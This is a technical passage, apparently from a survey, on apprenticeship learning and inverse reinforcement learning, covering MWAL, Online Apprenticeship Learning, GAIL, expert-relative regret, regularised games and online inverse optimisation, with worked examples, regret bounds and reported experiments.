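In this order the apprentice faces a known reward, so it has a deterministic optimal policy, which does at least as well as the expert. The best reply to any w therefore has a lead of zero or more, so v* ≥ 0, and the apprentice can at least match the expert even under the worst weights. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* points out that Abbeel and Ng's method has the same structure, in which either one set of weights separates the expert from everything the learner can do, or there is one mixture of the learner's policies that no set of weights separates from the expert.

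The same reasoning shows that the apprentice can do strictly better than the expert (v* > 0) exactly when the expert is not optimal for any admissible weighting. If the expert is optimal for even one, the reward player can choose that weighting, under which no policy outperforms the expert, so v* = 0.

### A game with two features

Suppose the features are speed and safety, and the expert's totals are (0.4, 0.5). The apprentice has a cautious policy with totals (0.2, 0.9) and a fast one with totals (0.9, 0.1). Subtracting the expert's totals gives the game matrix:

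| | Cautious | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Safety | 0.4 | −0.4 |

Each policy scores below the expert on one feature, and the reward player would put all the weight on that feature. If the apprentice drives cautiously with probability p, its lead over the expert is 0.5 − 0.7p on speed and 0.8p − 0.4 on safety. Both leads equal 0.08 at p = 0.6. This 60/40 mixture has totals of (0.48, 0.58), so it scores 0.08 above the expert for all non-negative weights that sum to 1.

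The apprentice is ahead of the expert only on average. On two trips in five it drives fast and has a safety total of 0.1, compared with the expert's 0.5. For any particular weighting, one of the two pure policies would do at least as well as the mixture, but the apprentice isn't given the weighting, so it can't determine which one.

The reward player chooses the weight w on speed. The cautious policy then leads the expert by 0.4 − 0.6w, and the fast policy leads by 0.9w − 0.4. The reward player does best by making these leads equal, which gives equilibrium weights of 8/15 on speed and 7/15 on safety.

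As long as both policies remain in the mixture, these weights depend only on what the apprentice can do, so they carry no information about the expert, including what the expert cares about. If a more reckless expert with totals (0.6, 0.3) replaces the original, the apprentice's best mixture changes to one third cautious and two thirds fast, and its lead falls to about 0.067, but the reward player's weights are still 8/15 and 7/15. Changing the expert shifts both columns of the matrix by the same amount, so the same weights still make the two policies equally good.

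### The MWAL algorithm

For a game with billions of columns, Syed and Schapire use the multiplicative-weights update. It keeps one weight for each row and never needs to list the columns. They call the result MWAL, for Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning. It runs for T rounds:

1. Average the recordings to get an estimate μ̂_E of the expert's feature expectations.
2. Set β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)), a number a little below 1.
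3. Define the rescaled lead on feature i as G̃(i, μ) = ((1 − γ)(μ(i) − μ̂_E(i)) + 2)/4, which lies between 0 and 1.
4. Give every feature a weight of 1.
5. At the start of each round, divide the weights by their sum to get w_t.
6. Plan a policy π_t that is optimal, or nearly so, for the reward w_t·φ(s).
7. Compute or estimate its feature expectations μ_t.
8. Multiply the weight of each feature i by β raised to the power G̃(i, μ_t), and go back to step 5 for the next round.
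9. After T rounds, return the mixed policy that picks one of π_1, …, π_T with equal probability.

Step 8 shrinks every weight, but least for the features on which the policy has done badly. Those features make up a larger share of the next reward, so they count for more when the planner chooses a policy. In the two-feature game, the cautious policy is the better reply to equal starting weights. It is slower than the expert, so speed's share of the weight rises. Once that share passes 8/15, the fast policy becomes the better reply and the share falls. The share keeps moving around 8/15, and over many rounds the planner picks the cautious policy about 60% of the time.

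Zahavy and colleagues give a short proof that this works, and it shows exactly where regret comes in:

v* ≤ (1/T) Σ w_t·(μ(π_t) − μ_E) ≤ min over w of w·(μ(ψ) − μ_E) + average regret

The first inequality holds because π_t is the best reply to w_t, and the best reply to any weights has a lead of at least v*. The second is the definition of regret for the reward player, whose loss in each round is the apprentice's lead. The comparator is the single weight vector that would have given the apprentice the smallest total lead over all T rounds. Low regret therefore means that the apprentice's total lead under the weights w_t is at most slightly larger than this minimum. The proof does not show that w_t gets closer to the weights behind the expert's behaviour.

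The full guarantee, Theorem 2 of Syed and Schapire, also allows for errors. With probability at least 1 − δ,

V(ψ) ≥ V(π_E) + v* − ε

provided that the number of rounds T and the number of recordings m satisfy

T ≥ 9 ln k / (2(ε′(1 − γ))²)

m ≥ 2 ln(2k/δ) / (ε′(1 − γ))²

Here ε′ is a third of what remains of ε after subtracting the approximation errors. These come from imperfect planning, imprecise estimates of feature expectations, recordings that stop too early, and features that can't express the reward exactly. The last kind has the largest effect because the theorem multiplies it by 2/(1 − γ), which is 20 when γ = 0.9.

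With ten features, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and ε′ = 1, the formulas give 1,037 rounds and 1,199 recordings. If there are no approximation errors, ε is 3. Returns in this setting lie between −10 and 10, so the apprentice could still fall short of the expert's value plus v* by 15% of that range. Cutting ε to 0.3 would take a hundred times as many rounds and recordings. These are worst-case figures, and Abbeel and Ng ran only 30 rounds in their driving experiments.

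Adding features increases the required rounds and recordings very little. With a million features instead of ten, the same accuracy takes 6,217 rounds and 3,501 recordings. Abbeel and Ng's formula for recordings, at ε = 3, gives 1,332 for ten features and about 390 million for a million. Most of that gap probably comes from the analysis, since Syed and Schapire believe that their count of recordings also applies to the projection algorithm. The proven bound on rounds is of order k ln k for the projection algorithm and of order ln k for Syed and Schapire's algorithm.

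### Overruling a bad driver

Syed and Schapire compared the two algorithms in a simulator of a busy three-lane highway, using three features. The collision feature was 0 while the car touched another car and 1/2 otherwise. The off-road feature was 0 on the grass and 1/2 otherwise. The speed feature was 1/2, 3/4 or 1 for the three available speeds. One expert drove at top speed and ignored collisions. The other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

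| Demonstrations from | Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | The expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Fast expert | Projection algorithm | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Fast expert | MWAL | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | The expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Bad expert | Projection algorithm | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Bad expert | MWAL | Medium | 0 | 0 |
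| Nobody | MWAL | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection algorithm reproduced both experts, including their faults. MWAL kept the fast expert's speed but had fewer than half as many collisions. Syed (2010) explains in *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards* that MWAL didn't slow down to avoid the remaining collisions because the true weights might all be on speed, in which case a slower apprentice would do worse than the expert.

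The guarantee doesn't explain the drop in collisions. The fast expert is optimal if only speed matters, so v* = 0 and copying the expert would also have satisfied the theorem. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) reports another result that the theorem doesn't explain. It solves the same max-min problem as a single linear program whose variables are the entries of the occupancy measure. The linear program gives one ordinary policy instead of a mixture, and on a 48 by 48 grid with 2,304 features it took 11 seconds, compared with 1,128 for the fastest version of MWAL. But with a driving expert who was best on speed and mediocre otherwise, the linear program's policy averaged 8.84 over 10,000 random weightings, while MWAL's averaged 9.83 and the expert's averaged 8.25. The order was the same for two other experts.

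Both methods have the same worst-case guarantee, so the difference must come from how they choose among policies with the same worst case. Syed suspects that MWAL tends to go on to improve the second-worst feature, then the third, while the linear program stops at any policy that meets the guarantee. He proves that multiplicative weights behave this way under certain conditions on the game, but only conjectures that this explains these results.

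MWAL drove sensibly when given the bad expert's demonstrations, but the demonstrations added nothing. The last two rows of the table show that its results were identical with the bad expert and with no expert. Running MWAL without an expert means setting μ_E to zero, so the algorithm looks for the policy with the best value under the worst weights. That policy drove as fast as it could without risking a collision or leaving the road. The designers had already settled that collisions and grass are bad when they chose the signs of the features, so MWAL did not have to judge what the expert should have been doing. A policy that is better on all three features beats the expert whatever the weights are.

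One can check this by supposing that the designers don't know whether each feature is good or bad. They can then include both the feature and its negative. Syed proves that an optimal apprentice must then match the expert exactly on that feature. If it collected more of the feature than the expert, it would collect less of the negative, and the reward player could make the lead less than zero by putting all the weight on the negative. That is impossible because v* ≥ 0. With both versions of every feature, an optimal apprentice would crash as often as the bad expert did.

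Whether MWAL should depart from an expert's behavior depends on whether its designers gave each feature the right sign. One of Abbeel and Ng's driving styles was to hit as many cars as possible, and their algorithm learned it, with a collision score of 0.133 against the demonstrator's 0.117. For a stunt driver, that would be a success. Given the same two minutes of driving, MWAL with the usual signs would avoid the other cars, as if the demonstrator had been incompetent. It's impossible to tell from the recordings which interpretation is correct, because a skilled driver trying to crash may produce the same totals as a hopeless one trying not to.

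The designers' choice of units also affects the result. Syed asks whether an apprentice would drive differently if the speed feature were in kilometres per hour instead of miles per hour. It would in the two-feature game, where multiplying all the speed totals by 1.6 raises the cautious share of the best mixture from 60% to 62.5%. The effect is small here, but nobody would think of choosing units as a statement about values.

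Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, make the designers' contribution explicit. Their designer writes down a guess ĉ at the expert's cost function, and the algorithm looks for a cost function c that minimises

α‖c − ĉ‖² + (the expert's cost under c − the lowest achievable cost under c)

The first term penalises departures from the guess, and the second penalises cost functions under which the expert performs poorly. The result depends mostly on the demonstrations when α is near zero, and mostly on the guess when α is large. If the expert is optimal and the first term is left out, the usual formulation picks arbitrarily among the cost functions that fit the expert's behaviour. The designer still has to choose α, which means deciding in advance how far to trust the expert.

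## Matching the expert while still learning how the world works

The algorithms in the previous section plan a new policy in every round, so they need a model of how the world responds to actions. A learner without a model has to build one by acting, and at first it will act badly. The bounds for the projection method and MWAL cover the number of recordings and planning problems, but not crashes during learning, which matter on a real road. In *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021) therefore measure the learner's performance in every episode, including the early ones.

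### Regret against the expert

Suppose the learner runs K episodes of H steps each, using policy π_k in episode k. It has N recordings of the expert and never observes a cost. Let ρ_k and ρ_E be the occupancy measures of π_k and of the expert's policy, with a separate entry for each step of the episode. The expected cost of episode k under a cost function c is then c·ρ_k. Apprenticeship regret is

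Reg_AL(K) = max over c in C of Σ (c·ρ_k − c·ρ_E)

where the sum runs over the K episodes and C is the class of costs the expert might care about. The comparator is the expert, and the loss is the cost under whichever single c makes the learner's whole run look worst. This c can't change from one episode to the next. Suppose an expert picks one of two routes at random on each trip, with equal chances. A learner that takes one route for the first half of its episodes and the other for the second half has zero regret, because any fixed cost function charges both of them the same total on average.

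In their analysis, Shani and colleagues let every entry of c take any value between 0 and 1. With a class this large, the learner can never outperform the expert. The worst c assigns 1 to everything the learner does more often than the expert and 0 to everything else, so the regret is zero only if the learner's average occupancy measure equals the expert's. MWAL's apprentice could outperform a bad driver because its designers had declared in advance which features were good, whereas nobody has done so here.

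### Splitting the regret

Shani and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which a policy player chooses π_k and a cost player chooses c_k, each using a no-regret algorithm. The estimate of ρ_E from the N recordings is ρ̂_E, and e is the largest error it causes in the expert's cost over all c in C. Using ρ̂_E in place of ρ_E changes the regret by at most Ke.

The cost player's regret, Reg_c, compares its choices with the single c that would have done the most damage over all K episodes. So for every c in C,

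Σ c·(ρ_k − ρ̂_E) ≤ Σ c_k·(ρ_k − ρ̂_E) + Reg_c

The policy player's regret, Reg_π, compares its choices with the cheapest single policy for the costs c_1, …, c_K. The expert's policy can't be cheaper than that, so

Σ c_k·ρ_k ≤ Σ c_k·ρ_E + Reg_π

Substituting this into the line above leaves Σ c_k·(ρ_E − ρ̂_E), which is again at most Ke. Altogether,

Reg_AL(K) ≤ Reg_π + Reg_c + 2Ke

The middle step is looser than necessary, because the policy player only needs to do as well as the expert, while Reg_π compares it with the lowest-cost policy. Later work exploits this slack.

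### The algorithm

Each episode of Online Apprenticeship Learning (OAL) has five steps:

1. Run π_k for one episode and add the observed transitions to a table, which serves as an estimated model of the world.
2. Use the model to estimate ρ̂_k, how often π_k takes each action in each state at each step.
3. Working backwards from the last step, estimate the remaining cost Q(s, a) of each action if the learner follows π_k afterwards. Subtract a bonus proportional to H√(S/n) from each cost, where S is the number of states and n is how often the learner has tried that action there. Replace negative estimates by 0.
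4. Multiply the probability of each action by exp(−ηQ(s, a)), and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. Add η′(ρ̂_k − ρ̂_E) to the cost function, and clip every entry to the range from 0 to 1.

The evaluation in step 3 is optimistic. It gives low cost estimates to actions the learner has rarely tried, so the learner tries them. Step 5 raises the cost of whatever the learner does more often than the expert. The updates in steps 4 and 5 are both forms of mirror descent, an online method that takes a small step to reduce the current loss and penalises distance from the current choice. Measuring that distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, gives the exponential-weights update in step 4, while squared distance gives the simple addition in step 5.

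The algorithm never solves a planning problem, whereas the projection method and MWAL each solve one per round. This saves little computation in a small tabular problem, because picking the best action at each state during the same backward pass would solve the planning problem. It saves much more when the policy is a neural network and solving the planning problem takes a complete training run.

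### What practice can't fix

Theorem 1 of Shani and colleagues bounds the three parts of the regret. With A actions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, it states that with high probability

Reg_AL(K) ≤ √(H⁴S²AK) + √(H³SAK²/N)

Dividing by K gives the average gap per episode:

average gap ≤ √(H⁴S²A/K) + √(H³SA/N)

The second term doesn't contain K, so if the number of recordings is fixed, the bound on the average gap does not fall to zero however long the learner practises. This is because the learner matches the recordings, which are only a sample of the expert's behaviour. If the expert turns left at a junction half the time but did so in seven of ten recordings, practice will bring the learner closer to turning left 70% of the time. The two terms are equal when N = K/(HS). With more recordings than that, limited practice adds more to the bound than limited recordings do.

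A better algorithm could shrink this second term but not remove it. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025) use the same kind of regret in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They construct a family of problems in which every algorithm needs at least on the order of σ²/ε² recordings to guarantee a gap of ε, where σ² is the variance of the total reward. Their algorithm fits a transition model by maximum likelihood and plans optimistically within it. It needs about σ² log|R|/ε² recordings, where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions.

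The number of recordings cloning needs depends instead on the number of candidate policies. Li and colleagues use this to work out when each approach should do better. If there is only one candidate reward, the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a known reward) and no recordings are necessary. Cloning has the advantage when a simple, deterministic expert acts in a very random world. A cloner only has to learn the expert's actions, which takes on the order of 1/ε recordings, while an apprentice has to estimate how often the expert reaches each state, which depends partly on luck and takes on the order of 1/ε² recordings.

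### Does an imitator need to explore?

Abbeel and Ng argued in 2005 that a learner with an expert to follow does not need to deliberately explore unfamiliar actions, in a related setting where the learner observes the true costs. Shani and colleagues point out that this argument requires on the order of 1/ε³ recordings, enough to estimate the model wherever the expert goes.

The experiment used a chain with two states and 32 steps. In the good state, one action keeps the learner there with probability 1 − α, and the other moves it to the bad state, which it can't leave. The expert always tries to stay in the good state. Each run lasted 10,000 episodes, and results were averaged over 400 random seeds for each number of recordings. Regret was consistently lower with the exploration bonus than without it for every value of α tested.

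When α was small, starting with a model estimated from the recordings helped almost as much as exploring, and doing both worked best. The estimated model helped little when α was large, because the expert had usually left the good state early and the recordings contained almost nothing about later steps in that state. More recordings lowered the regret only to a fixed level.

This is decent evidence that exploration matters when demonstrations are scarce, but the chain is a standard example of a problem that is hard to explore. The theorem is uninformative at this size because the first term of its bound, with constants and logarithms left out, is about 29 per episode after 10,000 episodes, and the maximum possible is 32.

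In another test, with 50 possible starting states, the same algorithm started from a cloned policy. When there were few recordings, it had much lower regret than cloning alone, which acts at random in any starting state missing from the recordings. The advantage almost disappeared once the recordings covered most of the starting states.

### A classifier as the opponent

The best-known algorithm of this family is older and came without a regret bound. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, in which the opponent is a neural network trained to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's. Its output D(s, a) is the estimated probability that a state-action pair came from the learner. In each round the algorithm runs the current policy, updates the classifier with one gradient step, and improves the policy slightly, using log D(s, a) as the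 cost. The cost is lowest for state-action pairs that the classifier attributes to the expert. The scheme comes from generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images that a classifier cannot distinguish from real ones.

Ho and Ermon arrived at GAIL by asking what policy results from inferring a cost function and then optimising it. If any cost function is allowed and complicated ones aren't penalised, the resulting policy has exactly the expert's occupancy measure. The inferred costs are the Lagrange multipliers on the constraint that learner and expert visit each state-action pair equally often. One can therefore match the occupancy measures directly and treat the cost function as a by-product. Exact matching works poorly with few recordings, however, because the learner can then never go anywhere that doesn't appear in them. GAIL instead minimises a smoother measure of the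 difference between the two occupancy measures.

On most of the larger simulated-robot tasks, GAIL reached at least 70% of the expert's performance for almost every number of recordings tested. It matched the expert on Humanoid, a simulated human body learning to walk, where cloning never got above 60%. Cloning needed fewer recordings than GAIL on a simple reaching task. GAIL's weakness was that it needed about as much practice as Ho and Ermon had used to train the experts from the true reward.

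Shani and colleagues compared GAIL with a neural-network version of OAL on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, using 10 expert recordings and five seeds per experiment. They tested OAL with costs that were linear in the state features and with costs from a neural network. Both versions outperformed GAIL with either of two policy update methods, and the linear costs did almost as well as the neural ones. This was surprising because Ho and Ermon had blamed linear costs for the failures of earlier apprenticeship algorithms.

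The comparison is a little less favourable to OAL than it looks. GAIL did badly on Humanoid, but Ho and Ermon had given it more practice and more recordings on that task. In their introduction, Shani and colleagues say only that their experiments suggest OAL is comparable to GAIL. The neural version also has no exploration bonus, so Theorem 1 doesn't apply to it. In Li and colleagues' later experiments with 64 recordings, GAIL scored 1,614 on Humanoid and a practical version of their model-based algorithm scored 5,816. The expert scored 5,885 and cloning scored 343. On the easier Hopper task, the two algorithms' scores were much closer, at 3,212 and 3,451.

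### Competing only with the expert

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* that the practice such a game requires can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the number of steps. For example, the reward player could hide the only reward at a single leaf of a tree of left-or-right choices. A learner looking for the best reply may have to visit every leaf, and with 30 choices there are about a billion of them. Theorem 1 is consistent with this because its bound grows with the number of states, and a tree of this depth has about two billion.

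The search seems unnecessary when the learner already has a recording of the expert's path. Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise with expert-relative regret. Let f_k be the reward function that the reward player picks in round k, and let V(π, f) be the value of policy π under f. Expert-relative regret is

Reg_E(K) = Σ [ V(π_E, f_k) − V(π_k, f_k) ]

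Ordinary regret, Reg_π, compares the learner with the best policy for the whole sequence of rewards instead of with π_E. The derivation above uses only the comparison with π_E, so Reg_E can replace Reg_π. If the expert's feature totals are known exactly, the average of the learner's policies is worse than the expert under the true reward by at most the sum of the two players' average regrets.

A variation on Ren and colleagues' example shows how much easier this is. The expert always turns left and reaches a leaf worth 1. The reward player puts a reward of 2 at some other leaf and moves it every round. A learner that plays the best reply has to search the whole tree again each time, and its policy keeps changing, but one that always turns left has an expert-relative regret of zero. The expert doesn't have to be optimal for the reward player's choices, because these only have to expose a difference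 between the expert and the learner.

The learner still needs an algorithm that matches the expert without a full search. Swamy and colleagues provide one by starting the learner's practice in states from the recordings. One of their algorithms first chooses a policy for the last step, practising only from states the expert reached at that point. It then holds this policy fixed and chooses one for the step before, and so on back to the start. Each choice is a one-step problem, and the total practice grows polynomially with H.

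The drawback is that the learner has practised where the expert goes and may end up somewhere else. Swamy and colleagues show that an average training error of ε can lead to a shortfall of εH², the same growth as in the classic bound for cloning. Their method can still do much better than cloning because it takes the learner's own later mistakes into account. In one of their examples, the goal is to stay in the top two of three rows, and the expert keeps to the middle one. If the learner's policy for the second step sometimes slips down a row, the learner finds in practice that it should move up on the first step. A cloner would go straight, as the expert did, and could then slip into the bottom row.

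A compromise called FILTER starts some practice runs in the expert's states and the rest in the usual way. On four of five simulated control tasks, with 25 recordings each, it found good policies considerably faster than an improved version of GAIL. Starting half the runs in the expert's states worked best for walking robots, while starting all of them there worked best in mazes, where the main difficulty is finding the way.

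All this assumes that someone can put the learner into an arbitrary state. That is usually easy in a simulator, but nobody can place a real car halfway through a skid. Ren and colleagues avoid the need for such resets by training on a mixture of the expert's recorded steps and the learner's own. Their algorithm HyPER also learns a model of the world and resets inside it. On walking tasks, HyPER matched or beat the other interactive methods with 150,000 steps of real interaction, compared with their million. Without any resets in the environment, it also beat cloning in a large maze where the earlier interactive methods, including FILTER, scored zero.

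Resets can also mislead a learner that cannot reproduce the expert's behaviour. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) points out that such a learner may become good at acting from the expert's states but still be unable to reach them. Ross and Bagnell's driver on the short road between two cliffs had a similar problem. The paper suggests starting practice from a broader range of states, including those that the best policy available to the learner would visit.

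### Faster rates with regularisation

Most of the bounds in this section shrink like 1/√K and 1/√N, so halving the gap takes four times as many practice episodes and four times as many recordings. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) improves these rates to 1/K and 1/N for a modified game. Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.01 then takes about a hundred episodes and a hundred recordings, instead of ten thousand of each.

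Their game adds two penalties. The policy player's penalty is τ times the KL divergence between its action probabilities and those of a reference policy, which might be a cloned policy or one that picks actions uniformly at random. The reward player's penalty is α/2 times the squared reward, averaged over a mixture of the expert's visits and the learner's. GAIL and several of its successors already used similar penalties because they worked in practice.

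The theorem allows unknown transitions and an expert who acts randomly. It assumes that the class of rewards is convex and not too complex, and that the learner's value estimates can represent one step of lookahead for every reward in the class. Both α and τ must stay fixed as the amount of data grows. Under these conditions, the theorem bounds the total amount that the two players could gain by deviating from their average strategies.

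The proof gains its speed from curvature. On the reward player's side, the noise from using N recordings distorts the comparison between two reward functions by roughly x/√N, where x is the distance between them. In the ordinary game nothing offsets this error. The quadratic penalty subtracts something like αx², and

x/√N − αx² ≤ 1/(4αN)

whatever x is. The real argument is harder because the reward player reuses the same recordings in every episode, so its choices depend on the noise. Zhou and colleagues deal with this by proving their noise bound for all pairs of reward functions at once, before substituting the ones the algorithm picked.

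For the policy player, a small error in an action's estimated value can normally change which action the learner chooses, causing a loss about as large as the error. The KL penalty makes the action probabilities change smoothly, so an error of size b causes a loss of only about b²/τ. Exploration bonuses typically shrink like 1/√k, so over K episodes their sum grows like √K, but the sum of their squares grows only like log K.

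The faster rate doesn't carry over to the ordinary gap between learner and expert. The penalties pull the solution away from pure imitation, and weakening them increases the constants in the bound. Suppose, roughly, that a penalty of strength τ shifts the result by an amount proportional to τ, and that the remaining error is 1/(τK). Choosing τ = 1/√K then minimises the total error, which is again of order 1/√K. Zhou and colleagues therefore present their result as compatible with the slower lower bounds that Foster and colleagues and Li and colleagues proved for unregularised imitation.

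## Choosing well from watching choices, without settling the objective

The learners in the previous section practised in one fixed world, but many experts face a different set of options each time. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical resident who learns by watching an attending physician. For each patient, the resident recommends one of several possible treatments and then sees which one the attending chose, but never learns the reason or how much worse the recommendation was.

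Researchers call this problem online inverse optimisation, or contextual recommendation. In round t the learner receives a menu of actions, each described by d numbers such as effectiveness, side effects and cost. The expert has fixed, hidden weights c_true and picks the action x_t with the highest value c_true·x. The learner has to pick its own action x̄_t before seeing x_t. Its regret is

Regret = Σ c_true·(x_t − x̄_t)

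The comparator is the best action in each round. This standard is realistic because one fixed set of weights determines all the best actions, and the learner sees those actions.

The learner's choices don't affect later menus, so there are no states or transitions to learn. An action can still be a complete plan, such as a route through a city. It can also be the feature expectations of a whole policy in a known MDP, and finding the best item on the menu is then an ordinary planning problem.

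### Two errors that are never negative

Bärmann, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *An Online-Learning Approach to Inverse Optimization*, analyse a learner that keeps an estimate c_t of the weights and picks whichever action is best under it. They look at two errors in each round:

objective error = c_t·(x̄_t − x_t)

solution error = c_true·(x_t − x̄_t)

The objective error is how much better the learner's pick looks than the expert's under the estimate. It can't be negative, because x̄_t is the best action for c_t. The solution error is the regret of the round, and it can't be negative because x_t is the best action for c_true. The learner can calculate only the objective error, since it doesn't know c_true. But the two add up to

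(c_t − c_true)·(x̄_t − x_t)

and this sum is the regret, in one round, of a standard online game. In that game the learner chooses a weight vector c_t and pays c_t·(x̄_t − x_t), and the comparator is c_true. The learner knows x̄_t − x_t at the end of the round, so it can run any no-regret algorithm for linear losses. Each error is at most the sum of the two, so a bound on the regret of this game also bounds the solution error, which the learner never observes.

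One suitable algorithm is online gradient descent. After each round it moves the estimate a small step η against the loss and projects it back onto the set of allowed weights:

c_{t+1} = projection of c_t − η(x̄_t − x_t)

Let L be the largest distance between two allowed weight vectors and K the largest distance between two actions on the same menu. If the allowed set is convex and contains c_true, projecting onto it can't increase the distance to c_true, so

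‖c_{t+1} − c_true‖² ≤ ‖c_t − c_true‖² − 2η(c_t − c_true)·(x̄_t − x_t) + η²K²

Adding this up over T rounds cancels the intermediate distances, so the total of both errors is at most L²/(2η) + ηTK²/2. This bound equals LK√T when η = L/(K√T), so the average error per round is then at most LK/√T.

If the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, multiplicative weights also works, with one weight per attribute. The average error is then at most 2K√(ln d / T), where K is now the largest difference between two actions on any single attribute. This bound is better when there are many attributes.

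A small objective error means little by itself. *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness* (2026) points out that a learner can make this error arbitrarily small by shrinking its estimate towards zero, without changing any of its choices.

### One round by hand

Suppose there are two attributes, the expert's weights are (0.6, 0.4) and the learner's estimate is (0.8, 0.2). The menu contains the actions (1, 0) and (0, 2). Under the estimate they are worth 0.8 and 0.4, so the learner picks (1, 0). Their true values are 0.6 and 0.8, so the expert picks (0, 2). The objective error is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and the solution error is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Their sum is 0.6, which matches the formula's result, (0.2, −0.2)·(1, −2) = 0.6.

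With a step size of 0.1, the estimate moves to (0.8, 0.2) − 0.1 × (1, −2) = (0.7, 0.4). These weights add up to 1.1, so the learner replaces them with the nearest pair of non-negative weights that adds up to 1, which is (0.65, 0.35). Under this new estimate the two actions are worth 0.65 and 0.70, so the learner now agrees with the expert.

The weights are still wrong, and repeating this menu will never correct them. Any estimate whose first weight is below 2/3 leads to the right choice here, and when the two picks agree, x̄_t − x_t is zero and the estimate does not change. The remaining error would lead the learner to a wrong choice only on a menu where the two sets of weights favor different options, such as (1, 0) against (0, 1.7).

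Bärmann and colleagues give a more extreme case. If every action on every menu scores zero on the first attribute, a learner that puts 99% of its weight on that attribute still chooses perfectly. They therefore don't expect the estimates to converge to the true values, and in their experiments the estimates didn't. In one simulation, 1,000 customers in turn chose from 1,000 goods within a limited budget, and the learner had to predict their purchases without knowing how much they valued each good. With multiplicative weights, the average of the two errors combined was 0.20 after 10 customers, 0.03 after 100 and below 0.01 after 1,000. The summed absolute difference between the learned and true values levelled off at about 0.1, out of a possible 2.

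They also stopped the updates after 100 rounds and had the learner continue with a fixed estimate. Choices made with the latest estimate remained about as good as those made with the true weights. Choices made with the average of the first 100 estimates were much worse, even though their theorem for randomly drawn menus covers the average. This result is consistent with the theorem, which bounds only the objective error.

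### Getting below √T

No algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T when an adversary chooses arbitrary linear losses. Here the losses are constrained because the expert's choices are optimal for c_true. Those choices are also more informative than noisy scores would be. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025) note in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* that a learner that sees only noisy values of its own choices can't avoid regret of order d√T.

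The first improvements were geometric. Whenever the learner's pick differs from the expert's, the learner knows that c_true·(x_t − x̄_t) ≥ 0, which rules out a large part of the remaining candidate weights. As Sakaue and colleagues recount, Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel tracked the remaining region and used its circumcentre as the estimate, which gave regret of order d⁴ log T. Gollapudi and colleagues used the centroid and got d log T. Roughly speaking, a cut through the centroid removes a fixed share of the volume. After about d log T cuts, the region shrinks to a scale of 1/T, where further errors hardly matter. But each cut makes the region harder to describe, so every round takes longer than the last.

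Sakaue and colleagues matched the d log T bound without keeping track of a region. Write a_t for the sum of the two errors in round t, which lies between 0 and some maximum B. They use the online Newton step, an algorithm that takes shorter steps in directions where it has already had a lot of feedback. For a small enough η it guarantees that

Σ (η a_t − η² a_t²) is at most of order d log T

Because a_t is between 0 and B, a_t² is at most B·a_t. The left-hand side is therefore at least η(1 − ηB) Σ a_t, and setting η = 1/(5B) shows that Σ a_t is at most of order B·d log T. This argument requires a_t to be nonnegative. In a general online game, positive and negative terms could cancel in the sum while the sum of their squares grew.

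A total regret of d log T grows without limit, even though the average per round tends to zero. As Cai and colleagues note, the resident keeps incurring regret over a long enough career. Gollapudi and colleagues had a second algorithm with finite total regret, but its bound was exp(O(d log d)), which is about 10¹⁰ for ten attributes, ignoring the constant in the exponent. They left open whether a finite bound could be polynomial in d.

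Restricting the menus gave partial answers. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Oki and Sakaue, 2026) proves a bound of order d log d for M-convex menus, a class that includes choosing a fixed number of items from a list. If feedback is corrupted in up to C rounds, the bound becomes (C + 1) d log d. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) assumes that actions are whole-number vectors and that the best action always beats the others by a clear margin. It shows that the learner then makes only finitely many mistakes.

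It might seem that friendlier menus would also help. Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization*, study menus drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Their learner picks an estimate that fits every choice seen so far. After T choices, with probability at least 1 − β, the chance that the expert's next pick is not among the best actions under the estimate is at most

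(2/T)(d + ln(1/β))

provided T is more than 2(d + ln(1/β)). For ten attributes, 1,000 choices and β = 0.05, this is 2.6%. The guarantee says little if the estimate rates many actions as equally good, so they choose one from well inside the set of weights that fit, where ties are unlikely. The chance of a mismatch then still falls like d/T, and adding up d/t over the rounds gives regret of order d log(T/d).

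Fatemi and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, but only for the learners they study, whose estimates fit all past choices. Later algorithms keep total regret finite even against an adversary. The logarithm therefore comes from requiring the estimate to fit all past choices, not from the problem itself.

### Learning from correct answers

A finite bound of order d for arbitrary menus came in August 2026, from research on a problem in language modelling. Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model on examples of good answers. A question often has many correct answers, but the training data show only one, so if the model gives a different answer, the data don't show whether it was also correct. The resident faces the same problem. Here the menu is the set of possible answers, and the expert's pick is the demonstrated answer.

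Behaviour cloning, the usual training method, maximises the likelihood of the demonstrated answers. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* shows that likelihood methods can fail in this setting. They have to model which of the correct answers the demonstrator tends to give, and that habit may be far more complicated than the rule for what counts as correct. The paper instead assumes only that the correct rule is on a finite list R. If the demonstrator is always right, the total shortfall is at most of order log |R|, however many questions arrive.

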